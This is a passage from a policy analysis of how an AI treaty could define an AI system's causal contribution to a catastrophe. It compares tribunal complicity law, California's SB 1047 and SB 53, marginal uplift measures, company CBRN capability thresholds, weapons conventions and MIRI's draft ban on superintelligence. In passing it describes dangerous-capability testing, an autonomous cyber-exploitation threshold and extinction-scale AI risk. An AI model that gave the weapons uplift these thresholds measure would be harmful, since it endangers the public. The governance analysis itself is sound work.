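The criminal tribunals, which try individuals, express the threshold differently. At the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a person aided a crime if the help had "a substantial effect" on it. IRMCT's *Aiding and abetting*, a page from the case-law database of the tribunal's successor body, quotes a 2004 appeal judgment holding that prosecutors need not prove that the help caused the crime or was a precondition for it. The Rwanda tribunal applied the same rule in a judgment that the Case Matrix Network quotes. Ndahimana, an official, argued that the attackers at a church had not needed him because they were already fully determined to kill. The appeal judges answered that the law did not require proof that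 his help was needed.

That is the answer a treaty drafter wants in case C, but another judgment complicates it. In the case of Charles Taylor, the former Liberian president, the appeal judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone said that merely providing the means for a crime is not enough. Where the crime is an isolated act, the "very fungibility of the means" may show that the accused is not sufficiently connected to it. Fungible means are easily replaced, and the three models in case C are fungible by design. The developer could therefore reuse its old defence to argue that its contribution was not substantial. Drafters can prevent this by stating that the availability of other AI systems does not make a contribution less substantial.

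At the International Criminal Court (ICC), the threshold for aiding a crime may be lower still. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, punishes anyone who "aids, abets or otherwise assists" and does not say how much help is needed. In a 2011 decision about a Rwandan rebel official, pre-trial judges suggested that aiding required a substantial contribution, but they required only a "significant" one from a person who contributes to a group's crime. Trial judges in a 2016 witness-bribery case held that aiding need not reach any particular level, as long as it furthered the offence. The appeal judges left the point open, and Ventura (2020) analyses it as one of three disputed issues in the case. The court has not become stricter since. Heinze (2025), in *The Trial Judgment in Yekatom and Ngaïssona*, calls its use of the aiding provision in a recent judgment "elastic".

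The 2011 decision ranks "significant" below "substantial", a distinction drafters could miss because most people use the words interchangeably. Moynihan reports that the International Law Commission avoided "material" in the final commentary on Article 16, apparently because it feared confusion with "material breach", the treaty-law term for a violation serious enough to justify ending or suspending a treaty.

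### What the helper must know

Each of these international rules combines a fairly low threshold of contribution with a demanding rule about the helper's state of mind.

| Rule | Contribution required | State of mind or foresight |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | "caused or materially enabled" | Developer must take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks |
| SB 53 | "materially contribute" | Risk must be foreseeable |
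| Article 16 | "contributed significantly" | Knowledge of the circumstances; the commentary adds intent to help |
| Yugoslavia tribunal | "substantial effect" | Knowledge that the acts assist the crime |
| ICC, aiding a crime | Disputed | Purpose of facilitating the crime |

Carelessness is not enough under Article 16. According to Moynihan, the Netherlands proposed covering a state that "should have known" what it was assisting, but the commission did not adopt the proposal. Commentators accept actual knowledge or near-certainty. They disagree about whether intent is also required, because the article mentions only knowledge, while the commentary says that the aid must be given "with a view to" facilitating the wrongful act.

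At the Yugoslavia tribunal, knowledge was enough, and the helper did not have to share the killer's aims. He also did not have to know exactly which crime would follow, as long as he knew that one of several would probably be committed and one of them was. The ICC's aiding provision is stricter and requires the helper to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime. Rethinking SLIC's *An arms trade case at the International Criminal Court* objects that people often treat this as the Rome Statute's only standard for complicity, when knowledge can satisfy the provision on contributing to a group's crime.

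An AI company would almost never meet any of these standards, because it serves millions of customers and usually learns of an attack from the news. If drafters copied the complicity rules whole, the agreement would apply mainly to developers who had been warned about a particular user and kept serving that user. If they copied only "contributed significantly" and left out knowledge, the phrase would cover far more than it does in the law it came from, where the knowledge requirement protects most suppliers of ordinary goods.

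SB 53's foreseeability test is a compromise between the two. A developer can foresee that somebody will misuse its model to make a weapon without knowing who or when. Foreseeability suits an agreement about prevention better than a knowledge standard does, because safeguards have to be in place before any particular attacker appears. To punish individual executives as well, a treaty would need a standard closer to the criminal one.

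### How much is "substantial"?

Critics object that "material" and "substantial" don't specify an amount, so a developer cannot tell in advance whether its model's help would count, and two honest investigators could disagree afterward. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, a newsletter article opposing the bill, argued that almost none of the bill's terms were particularly clear and that courts would have to decide what "precise instructions" meant.

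American lawyers have had much the same argument about "substantial factor". The American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and practitioners that publishes influential summaries of the common law, adopted the phrase as its test of legal cause in 1934 and kept it in 1965. It was useful for overdetermined harm, such as a house destroyed by two merging fires. But courts also began using it in ordinary cases, where jurors could wrongly excuse someone because his part seemed small, even though the harm would not have happened without him, or blame someone whose conduct had made no difference to the outcome.

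The American Law Institute dropped the phrase "substantial factor" from its third Restatement of Torts. The volume on physical harm, published in 2010, returns to the but-for test and, where there are several sufficient causes, counts each of them. A person whose part in such a combination was trivial is not liable. The US Supreme Court was similarly critical of the substantial contribution standard in *Burrage v. United States* (2014), about a man who died after taking heroin with several other drugs. Prosecutors wanted the dealer's heroin to count as a contributing cause, but the court insisted on but-for cause and asked how much more likely a drug would have to make a death before its contribution was substantial.

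The institute's replacement still releases the developer in case C, because the attacker used only one of the three models. "Substantial factor" is vague, but few people would accept the answer that the more precise rules give in this case.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of SB 1047's sponsors, replied instead that "materially enabled" was consistent with ordinary tort law, the law of civil wrongs (Calvin, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*). Calvin's example is an attacker who modifies a safe model to make it dangerous. If the attacker could "just as easily" have built a dangerous model from scratch, and access to the developer's model did not help, he argues, then the developer neither caused nor materially enabled the harm.

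That example is easy because both conditions hold. In case C the attacker could just as easily have gone elsewhere, but the model he used did help, and Calvin does not say which condition decides the matter. Under ordinary tort law, the developer might win. California's courts still use "substantial factor", which their standard jury instruction describes as more than a remote or trivial factor. But the instruction has an optional sentence under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. A court that read "materially enabled" this way would bring back the but-for test.

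Courts applying a treaty do not share a single body of tort law. The House of Lords held in 1956 that a contribution to a worker's lung disease was "material" if it was more than negligible. An English judge might therefore find a material contribution where a Californian judge would not, without either of them misreading the treaty.

Replacing "substantial" with a percentage would not help, because there is no common unit for measuring how much a model's advice contributed to an attack. When twenty states pollute a sea, investigators can measure each state's share in tonnes. But an attack needs knowledge, materials and opportunity, and it fails if any of them is missing, so the whole result could be attributed to each.

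The tribunals have a more promising measure for people who aided a crime by failing to act. Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal interpreted "substantial effect" to mean that the crime would have been "substantially less likely" if the person had acted. Investigators could similarly ask whether the harm would have been substantially less likely if a developer had included a safeguard it left out. They would still have to decide how much less likely is enough, but experiments could help them estimate the difference.

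A legal standard can work even if it is vague. Negligence law depends on "reasonable care", which names no quantity either, but courts can apply it because thousands of earlier decisions show what it means in practice. An agreement that covers only catastrophes will hopefully never have enough cases to build a comparable record, so its drafters need to provide guidance themselves. They could attach an annex of hypothetical cases like Moynihan's airbase and jeeps, or define a substantial contribution as help that made a difficult step in the attack materially easier. The International Law Commission's 1978 commentary used almost those words. States would still argue about borderline cases, but they would know what kind of evidence to bring.

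### Translators, calendars and other ordinary tools

A loose contribution test works worst in case E, where the attackers use a model only for translation and scheduling. If two of them share no language, the translations may have been important to the plan. An investigator could sincerely conclude that the model played a significant part, and the agreement would then cover nearly every large attack.

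The Hyperdimensional article illustrates this point with a hypothetical 1980s law that made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm done with a computer, and argues that the industry would have been worse for it. SB 1047 was narrower, because the model had to materially enable the harm and the developer's duty was to take reasonable care. But a treaty that said only "contributed to" would be almost as broad as the hypothetical law.

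The Yugoslavia tribunal faced a similar problem in the case of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief whose forces had supplied the Bosnian Serb army. In 2013 its appeal judges required proof that aid was "specifically directed" to the crimes. They said that general assistance that could be used for both lawful and unlawful activities would not usually be enough by itself. Less than a year later, a differently composed appeal bench rejected the requirement as contrary to customary law and went back to requiring substantial effect and knowledge. IRMCT's *Specific direction* quotes the later judgment.

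Requiring specific direction would keep case E out of an AI agreement, but it would probably exclude case A as well. A developer does not direct its model's scientific help towards a mass killing any more than it directs the translations. Drafters therefore do better to look at the help the attacker received than at the product or the developer's aims. The Perišić judges cited a British military trial of 1946 that shows the difference. Two men had supplied concentration camps with a poison gas that also had ordinary uses, and they argued that it was meant for lawful purposes. The court convicted them after reviewing evidence that they had arranged for SS units to be trained in using the gas to kill people, a kind of help with no ordinary use.

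A general-purpose model can also give specific help. When it guides the untrained man in case A through the steps of making a weapon, its guidance is specifically connected to the attack, even though the same model helps other people with their homework. The translations and calendar entries in case E have no such connection. SB 53 makes roughly this distinction with the phrase "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a weapon, and a treaty could use similar wording for other methods of attack.

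Some tasks would remain hard to classify. Suppose a different team lacks the technical knowledge and asks a model to translate a weapons manual from a language that none of its members can read. The model does the same routine work as in case E, but here the translation gives the team the expertise it lacked. A court could reasonably call this either expert assistance or mere translation, so drafters who want such help to count should say so.

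## Marginal uplift: the AI system added to what the attacker could already do

A clause based on marginal uplift would cover a model that makes mass killing easier, but not one that only repeats information available in a library.

The main argument for a marginal uplift standard is that controls on AI can only remove the danger that AI adds. If a would-be poisoner can find a page in a textbook, a state that makes developers block the same page hinders students, doctors and toxicologists without saving anyone. Supporters of the but-for test argue in much the same way, but their test requires a yes or no answer about each catastrophe, while uplift is a matter of degree. An official can conclude that a model raises an attacker's chance of success from one in a thousand to five in a thousand without deciding whether a particular attacker would have failed without it. That makes uplift well suited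 to assessing models before release, when there is no attack to investigate. It is also easier to test than "substantial contribution", because researchers can give a model to some people and not to others and compare how they do.

Such a clause covers case A fairly easily, since the man was untrained and the model guided him through scattered public facts. It does not cover case E, because the attackers could have found a translator and a calendar anywhere. The outcome in case C depends on whether the two rival models count as part of the baseline. The clause fits case D poorly because nobody was trying to attack a hospital, so there was no attacker whose ability the agent could have increased.

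### From open models to company policies

The idea became prominent in a dispute about open-weight models. In 2023, several researchers warned that such models could help people make weapons or run scams. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues replied in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that such warnings mean little without a comparison to the risk that exists without open models. They proposed that anyone assessing a misuse risk should first identify the threat, then describe the risk and defences that exist without open models, and then present evidence of what open models add. The assessor should also consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and state any assumptions. The paper found that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk.

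The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, took a similar approach in its July 2024 report on open-weight models. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act, but not restrict the release of model weights for now.

Both publications were mainly about what *openness* adds, but a treaty drafter usually wants to know what *AI* adds, and the two answers can be very different. If a new model would greatly help an amateur but an equally capable one is already free to download, publishing the new model's weights adds little to the substantial help AI already provides.

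AI companies now use marginal reasoning for both questions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, reserves its closest tracking for dangers that are "net new", meaning that the outcome was out of reach with existing tools, such as those of 2021, "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". This wording handles case B well, because the skilled team could always have killed people, but not 3,000 of them within six months.

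OpenAI also addresses marginal risk from competitors. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that this does not meaningfully increase overall risk and that OpenAI announces the change and stays more protective than the competitor. Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, on the grounds that society cares about the total risk.

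That is reasonable for one company, but if every company reasons this way, standards can fall everywhere. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn of this kind of weakening in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review of twelve companies' policies. A treaty could prevent this, since states can promise to hold all their developers to the same standard at once.

### "Significantly more difficult" in SB 1047

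California's SB 1047 began with an uplift test. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) sets out the bill as it stood in March 2024. Under that version, a large model had a "hazardous capability", the bill's central term, if people could use it to cause certain harms that were "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The harms resembled those in the final bill and included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and at least $500 million of damage from a model acting criminally on its own.

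Because the phrase is "a covered model", the comparison removes every covered model, including those of other developers. If all three models in case C are large enough to be covered, the developer could not defend itself by pointing to its two rivals. The covered category included models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any others expected to perform about as well.

The rest of the clause was less successful. It did not specify for whom the harm had to be more difficult to cause without the model, though a model might make a weapon far easier to build for a biology student and hardly any easier for a professor. It also set no measure of difficulty, such as time, money or the chance of success. The comparison makes little sense for a model that acts on its own, because damage done by a model is always impossible without one.

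This vagueness mattered because of the legal consequences. Before training a model, a developer had to determine whether it could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability, with a safety margin and allowing for later modifications by other people, and certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury. A company executive would therefore have had to swear to how hard an attack would be with and without a model that did not yet exist. Developers who could not rule out the capability had to adopt safeguards, including a means of shutting the model down, and hold off training if an unreasonable risk remained.

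The legislature's final text used "caused or materially enabled" instead. The committee wrote its analysis before that change, so it does not explain the sponsors' reasons, but the two texts suggest that one was the difficulty of applying "hazardous capability" to a disaster that had already happened, since the term describes a model. The final bill's term, "critical harm", describes an event, so the same definition can be used both to forecast a disaster and to investigate one. The sponsors kept the comparison with a library but moved it into an exclusion for publicly accessible information, where it applied to what a model had told someone rather than to how much it had helped.

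### Difference and ratio

Let *p*₀ be an attacker's probability of success without the AI system and *p*₁ the probability with it. Uplift can then mean either of two quantities:

- the difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, in percentage points;
- the ratio, *p*₁ / *p*₀, which statisticians call the relative risk.

They can point in opposite directions, as two invented attackers show.

| Attacker | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
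|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained person | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4 points | 5 | 4 |
| Skilled team | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 | 200 |

A newspaper that reports that AI makes the untrained person five times as likely to succeed and a developer who replies that it adds less than half a percentage point to the chance of success could both be right. If a treaty covers only models that at least double the chance of success, it includes the help to the untrained person but misses the help to the skilled team. If it instead requires an increase of at least five percentage points, it includes only the help to the skilled team.

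Each measure also has limits. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 / *p*₀. A team that already has a 60% chance of success cannot double it, however good the model. If nobody succeeds without AI, *p*₀ is zero and the ratio is undefined. The difference has neither problem, but a small difference can look harmless even when it applies to many people. For a fixed number of attempts, the expected number of additional successes is that number multiplied by the difference, so an increase of 0.4 percentage points across 1,000 attempts means four more catastrophes on average.

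AI may also encourage attempts by people who would not otherwise have tried. Suppose 100 people would attempt an attack without AI, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and 300 would attempt it with AI, each with a 0.5% chance. The expected number of successes rises fifteenfold, from 0.1 to 1.5, although each person's chance rises only fivefold. Experimenters will miss this effect if they assign the task to volunteers, because all the volunteers attempt it with or without AI.

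Neither measure shows the uplift in case B if "success" means any attack by the team. The team would have succeeded anyway, so the difference is zero and the ratio is one. Drafters can define success as an attack of a certain size by a certain deadline, or they can measure expected harm, which is the probability of success multiplied by the number of deaths. In case B, expected harm rises from 1,000 deaths to 3,000.

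### What an uplift clause must fix

An uplift clause needs to settle five things:

- Actor: whose ability counts, including their training, money and number of helpers.
- Task: what they are trying to do, from a single laboratory procedure to a complete attack.
- Baseline: what they are assumed to have without the AI system.
- Measure: difference, ratio, expected harm, time saved or money saved.
- Size: how large the increase must be.

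A clause that specified all five might cover any AI system that "at least doubles the probability that a person with an undergraduate degree in biology completes a listed task within six months, or raises it by five percentage points, compared with the same person using the internet without AI". The figures are placeholders, but two laboratories could test a model against this wording with some hope of agreeing, which they could not do with "significantly more difficult".

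Drafters must also decide whether to measure a model with or without its safeguards. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and treats the result as a lower bound on what attackers could extract. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry also ask whether people have become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the model. A well-guarded model could show large uplift in OpenAI's test but add very little to the likelihood that Anthropic asks about. A treaty's drafters can better decide which models to cover by measuring uplift without safeguards, because safeguards can fail and thieves can remove them. They can then measure it with safeguards to judge whether the developer has done enough.

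### The thresholds that companies use

AI developers' own policies show how much of this list they have been willing to specify. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, collects the wording of twelve companies' policies as of December 2025. Some of these policies have since changed. Anthropic's current policy took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to meet Californian and European legal requirements, repeats the biological and chemical thresholds of its 2025 policy. The table uses these two newer documents, the September 2025 wording for Google DeepMind, and the policies in METR's collection for Meta and Amazon.

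| Company | Actor | Task | Baseline | Required help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | "meaningful" |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Not stated | "significantly help" |
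| Anthropic, novel weapons | Well-resourced team | Design and deploy a new weapon | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Replaces a world-leading specialist |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Reference scenarios for CBRN weapons | No generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta | From small low-skill cells to expert groups | Listed threat scenarios | Implied by "uniquely" | "uniquely enable", at the highest level |
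| Amazon | Non-expert | Produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | Public research and tools | "material uplift" |

All six thresholds identify an actor and a task, which SB 1047's early clause did only in part, and most give some kind of baseline. None quantifies the help, so Amazon's "material uplift" could mean a 10% improvement or a tenfold one. Stelling and colleagues found this to be a general weakness. They scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and many thresholds relied on subjective words without measurable conditions.

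A company can tolerate this ambiguity because its own executives decide when it has crossed a threshold, and they can choose to be cautious. OpenAI, for example, has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Treaty negotiators cannot rely on the same goodwill, since a government defending its leading company would naturally choose the narrower reading.

Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to being measurable, because expected harm combines probability with scale, and it would cover case B. But "severe scale" still needs a number, and the calculation needs an estimate of how many people would try. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released in April, added "tracked capability levels", which Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, describes as tiers below the company's existing red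 lines. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed a model's CBRN capabilities against both the new tiers and the red lines. Treaty drafters could copy this arrangement, with a lower level that triggers only reporting and a higher one that triggers controls.

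Meta's highest threshold is closer to a but-for test than an uplift test, because a model "uniquely" enables an attack only if nothing else could replace it. It has the same problem with case C as the but-for test, because if three models are equally helpful, none of them is unique. Meta uses degrees of uplift for its lower levels.

The companies rely much less on comparisons with a baseline in cybersecurity. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, regardless of what attackers could already do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that the company's Astra model was the first to meet this threshold. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building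 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Drafters should therefore treat the current wording as provisional.

### Four kinds of help in case A

The comparison with a library can mislead, as case A shows. Every fact the man needs is public, so a developer could argue that its model added nothing. Whether the developer is right depends on what the model did for him.

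If the AI system supplied only facts, the developer can fairly argue that it added little to what the attacker could already do. The attacker could have found each fact with a search engine, so the system just saved him some time.

Guidance is different because, even with a library that contains the answers, the man does not know which facts matter, what order they go in, or which of two conflicting sources is wrong. Even modest guidance can add up over a long task. Suppose his attack has five independent steps, and he has a 25% chance of getting through each one alone. His chance of completing all five is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If a model raises his chance at each step to 35%, the total becomes 0.35⁵, or about 0.5%. A test of a single step would show a 1.4-fold improvement, even though the chance of completing the whole attack had risen about fivefold. This is a strong reason to define the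 task as the complete attack, or at least to combine the results for its steps.

In troubleshooting, the man describes a failed attempt and the model works out the likely cause. Few books can do this, because the answer depends on what he did. He would normally need an experienced colleague, who might call the police or refuse to help.

Finally, the model may do the work itself, by ordering supplies or operating laboratory equipment. The attacker's own skill then matters much less. Developers have begun testing for this. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation in which OpenAI's model had to carry out as much of a simulated laboratory workflow as it could on its own, using three harmless organisms.

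OpenAI's three CBRN tiers follow this order only roughly. The lowest tier covers minimal advantage over public information, and its examples include finding the relevant literature, "step-by-step procedural guidance with specific parameters" and troubleshooting common failures. The middle tier requires help similar to talking with an expert, which a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet or in manuals and which leads to *successful* troubleshooting. In the top tier, the model can run the whole process from design to deployment. OpenAI therefore sorts help by its quality and effect as well as its form. A treaty should do the same, because a rule covering all "step-by-step guidance" would include much ordinary laboratory teaching, and an exemption for everything built from public facts would exclude case A.

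Most of the companies' thresholds also describe someone with more training than the man has. OpenAI's "novice" has a basic technical background and Anthropic's example is a science graduate, while he has no scientific training. A model that meets either threshold might still be of little use to him, and a trial with biology students would not show whether it would help him.

### Novices or experts

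Critics of these thresholds argue that the focus should be on experts rather than novices, because experts will become dangerous first. A trained scientist may be missing only one piece of knowledge, while someone who has never worked in a laboratory will probably fail at some practical step even with a model's help. If so, a treaty that applies only once there is evidence of novice uplift will apply too late.

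OpenAI's findings give some support to this order of events. According to METR, the company reported that its o1-preview model could help experts plan to reproduce known biological threats. It later described another system, deep research, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 OpenAI expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the high-risk level and was concerned about "novice uplift". So help for experts came first, but OpenAI rated it the lesser danger, presumably because experts could already do much of the work.

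Trained people are also a concern. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had scientists and plenty of money but failed in its attempts at biological weapons. A group like that might need only good troubleshooting to succeed. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development". McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported that multiple accounts were involved. This is evidence that trained people seek such help, but it does not establish that they intended an attack or how much the model would have added to what they could do.

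The case for watching novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose 2,000 untrained people and 20 experts each attempt an attack over some period. A model that raises the novices' chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5% adds eight expected successes, while one that raises the experts' chance from 20% to 40% adds four. But if an expert's attack kills ten times as many people, the experts account for most of the additional deaths. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones well enough to settle which group matters more.

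A treaty can cover attackers of different skill levels. Anthropic has one threshold for people with basic training who make known weapons and a second for well-resourced teams that make new ones. Its example of such a team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The new weapon must be capable of consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model meets this second threshold if it can replace an expert whom the team would otherwise have to recruit from perhaps a few hundred people in the world. In the version of its policy that METR quotes, Microsoft gives the same "high" rating to a model that meaningfully helps an expert with a new threat and to one that meaningfully helps a moderately skilled person with a known threat.

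A treaty needs different measures, as well as different thresholds, for novices and experts. Novices start with almost no chance of success, so a ratio will show a change that looks tiny in percentage points. Experts may start with a chance that is too high to double, so for them a treaty should use the difference in percentage points, or the time and scarce staff that a model saves.

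## No causal test: rules on capability and assistance

The but-for, contribution and uplift tests all require someone to work out what part an AI system played in a catastrophe, or would play in a future one. Drafters can avoid this by forbidding the conduct itself. A state would then break the agreement by allowing a forbidden kind of model or a forbidden kind of help, even if no one had died. Drunk-driving laws work the same way, since the police do not have to wait for a crash or show that a sober driver would have avoided it.

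### The case for leaving causation out

A causal test that only works after the event is useless against the catastrophes an agreement most needs to prevent, because they might leave no court to hear the case. The preamble of MIRI's draft agreement warns that superintelligence would lead to "the deaths of all people", which would leave no claimant, no investigator and no state to pay compensation. A somewhat smaller disaster that destroyed governments and their records would leave survivors, but they would have few ways of establishing what had caused it.

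Officials can also apply causal tests before any harm occurs, by forecasting what a system would cause, but the forecasts have to be good enough to act on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that they are not, because nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it. If so, a state that required a convincing causal forecast before restricting a system would probably fail to stop the first really dangerous one.

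Even where courts survive a catastrophe, proof comes late. The International Court of Justice ruled on Srebrenica twelve years after the killings. Investigators of an AI-assisted attack might be quicker, but other people could keep using the same model in the meantime, and if its weights were open, no government could recall the copies.

A state can also breach international law without causing any damage, as the court confirmed in its climate opinion. Weapons treaties have worked this way since the 1970s.

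### Bans on assistance

Each party to the Chemical Weapons Convention promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and never "to assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention forbids (*Article I General Obligations*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). "Anyone" includes private groups, so a government that knowingly taught a sect to make nerve gas would be in breach even if the sect never made any.

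*The prohibition to assist, encourage or induce prohibited activities*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), analyses the same words in the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. According to the ICRC, a state can breach the ban by acting or by failing to act, whether or not the forbidden activity takes place. The ICRC also quotes a commentary on the chemical convention that counts "technological-scientific know-how" as assistance, which fairly describes what the untrained man in case A gets from the model. If his weapon was chemical and a government agency had knowingly given him the same guidance, the agency's state would already have broken the convention. The convention reaches private developers only indirectly, because it binds states and relies on them to pass criminal laws for everyone else. An AI treaty would need a similar duty to legislate.

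The ban still involves some causation. The ICRC infers a threshold like that of Article 16 on state responsibility, under which the conduct must "contribute significantly" to the forbidden act, or be likely to do so in the normal course of events. Drafters who copied the ban would avoid the but-for question but still have to decide what counts as significant. The main advantage would be timing, since officials could judge the help when a model gives it, from its content and what it would ordinarily lead to. Drafters would want to keep some such threshold, because without it "in any way" would cover the translations and calendar entries in case E.

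Governments also disagree about what assistance means. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines has the same wording, and the United Kingdom counts training others to use mines and planning their use as assistance under it. Australia declared that it would read "assist" as "actual and direct physical participation". On the Australian reading, a model that only gave advice would not be assisting. During the nuclear negotiations Sweden proposed adding the word "intentionally", but other states did not accept it. An AI treaty that borrowed the phrase without defining it would be open to these disputes too.

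### Definitions based on purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention also defines a chemical weapon without referring to any injury. The definition published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, covers toxic chemicals and their precursors "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". To fall within the exception, their types and quantities must also be consistent with those purposes. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

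An inspector who finds a toxic chemical therefore has to find out what the owner wants it for and whether the type and amount fit that purpose, but does not have to show that it has hurt anybody or would. A factory that stores a hundred times more of a chemical than its products need would have to explain why. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls the rule about purpose the "general purpose criterion" and the check on types and amounts the "principle of consistency". It adds that a chemical can be a weapon even if it is not on any of the convention's lists, so the definition covers a new poison as soon as someone invents it.

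The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar definition. In *BTWC Text* (1972), the parties promise not to develop or keep biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Its ban on assistance is narrower than the chemical convention's, because it covers help to "any State, group of States or international organizations". UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office, uses "anyone" instead. The difference matters for AI because the person helped is likely to be a private individual. The convention also forbids transfers of agents, weapons and equipment to "any recipient whatsoever". Read literally, neither rule covers scientific advice to a lone attacker, so the chemical convention is the better model.

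A definition based on purpose suits general-purpose AI poorly. The company in case A trained its model to sell to students, offices and programmers, so its purpose was peaceful and the definition would not apply. Quantity doesn't help either, because one copy of a model is enough for both the homework and the attack. Type may be more useful. If a company said it was building a shopping assistant but had trained it on detailed work about making viruses more contagious, an inspector could reasonably doubt the explanation. A purpose test could therefore work for specialised models, such as one that a military laboratory trains to design toxins, but a treaty would need another rule for the models most people use.

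### Knowledge and risk in the Arms Trade Treaty

*The Arms Trade Treaty* (United Nations, 2013) regulates goods that remain legal, which makes it a closer analogy for AI than the bans on chemical and biological weapons. It covers exports of conventional arms, from small arms to warships, and a state can breach it before the arms are used. A state must not authorise an export if it knows at the time that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Otherwise, it must assess whether the arms could be used to "commit or facilitate" serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism or organised crime. It must also consider measures that could reduce the risk, and refuse the export if an "overriding risk" remains.

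The knowledge rule, like the rules on complicity, would seldom affect AI developers. The risk rule is more promising because a regulator could apply it before a model's release, and the treaty does not expressly require a comparison with what the buyer could get elsewhere. The developer in case C would therefore have no automatic defence, although a friendly government might still treat the rival models as one of the "relevant factors" it must consider.

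But the risk rule depends on knowing the buyer. An arms exporter deals with a particular customer and can request documents about how the customer will use the weapons. A developer releases a model to millions of people, some of whom will almost certainly use it to facilitate a crime. A regulator who refused models on that ground would refuse them all, so in practice the regulator would have to estimate how much help a model gives and how much harm might follow, which is close to measuring uplift.

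The exporting state also makes the assessment, and the treaty does not define "overriding". The United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* status record lists 118 parties, and the freedom to judge their own exports may be one reason so many have joined. A similar rule for AI would have each government assess its own leading companies. If new information emerges after approval, the treaty only encourages a state to reassess, and an open-weight model could not be withdrawn once it had been released.

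### A ban on development

MIRI's governance team published its draft agreement in November 2025, and MIRI summarised it in May 2026. The draft goes further than the weapons treaties by restricting the development of AI itself, whatever the developer's purpose. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as an AI so capable that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a model against that definition. The team would prefer to limit capabilities directly but cannot predict them, so the draft limits the computation used in training and presumes that a developer who exceeds the limits without authorisation has a forbidden aim.

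Up to this point the draft contains no causal test, but Article I also forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI", and the definition of dangerous activities covers those that "substantially increase the risk" of ASI being created. These contribution tests link an activity to a future capability instead of to deaths. Like SB 53's "materially contribute", they don't specify how large the contribution must be.

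Suppose a university team finds a way to train a medical model with a tenth of the usual computation. The draft permits research on medical applications but restricts training improvements that would greatly raise the capabilities of general-purpose systems or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed for superintelligent ones. If the team's method also works for general-purpose systems, officials have to judge how much closer it brings the world to a system that nobody has built. The problem in case C also arises if three teams publish the same shortcut in the same week. Each can say that its own paper made no difference, because the other two would have been enough.

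Article I of the draft covers only activities that materially advance towards superintelligence "as described in this Agreement", which suggests that the later articles settle what counts. But the article on research uses "materially advance" again to describe what it restricts. The same article forbids states to assist banned research, including by funding, teaching or publishing it, so whether a professor's lecture is allowed could depend on what the phrase means.

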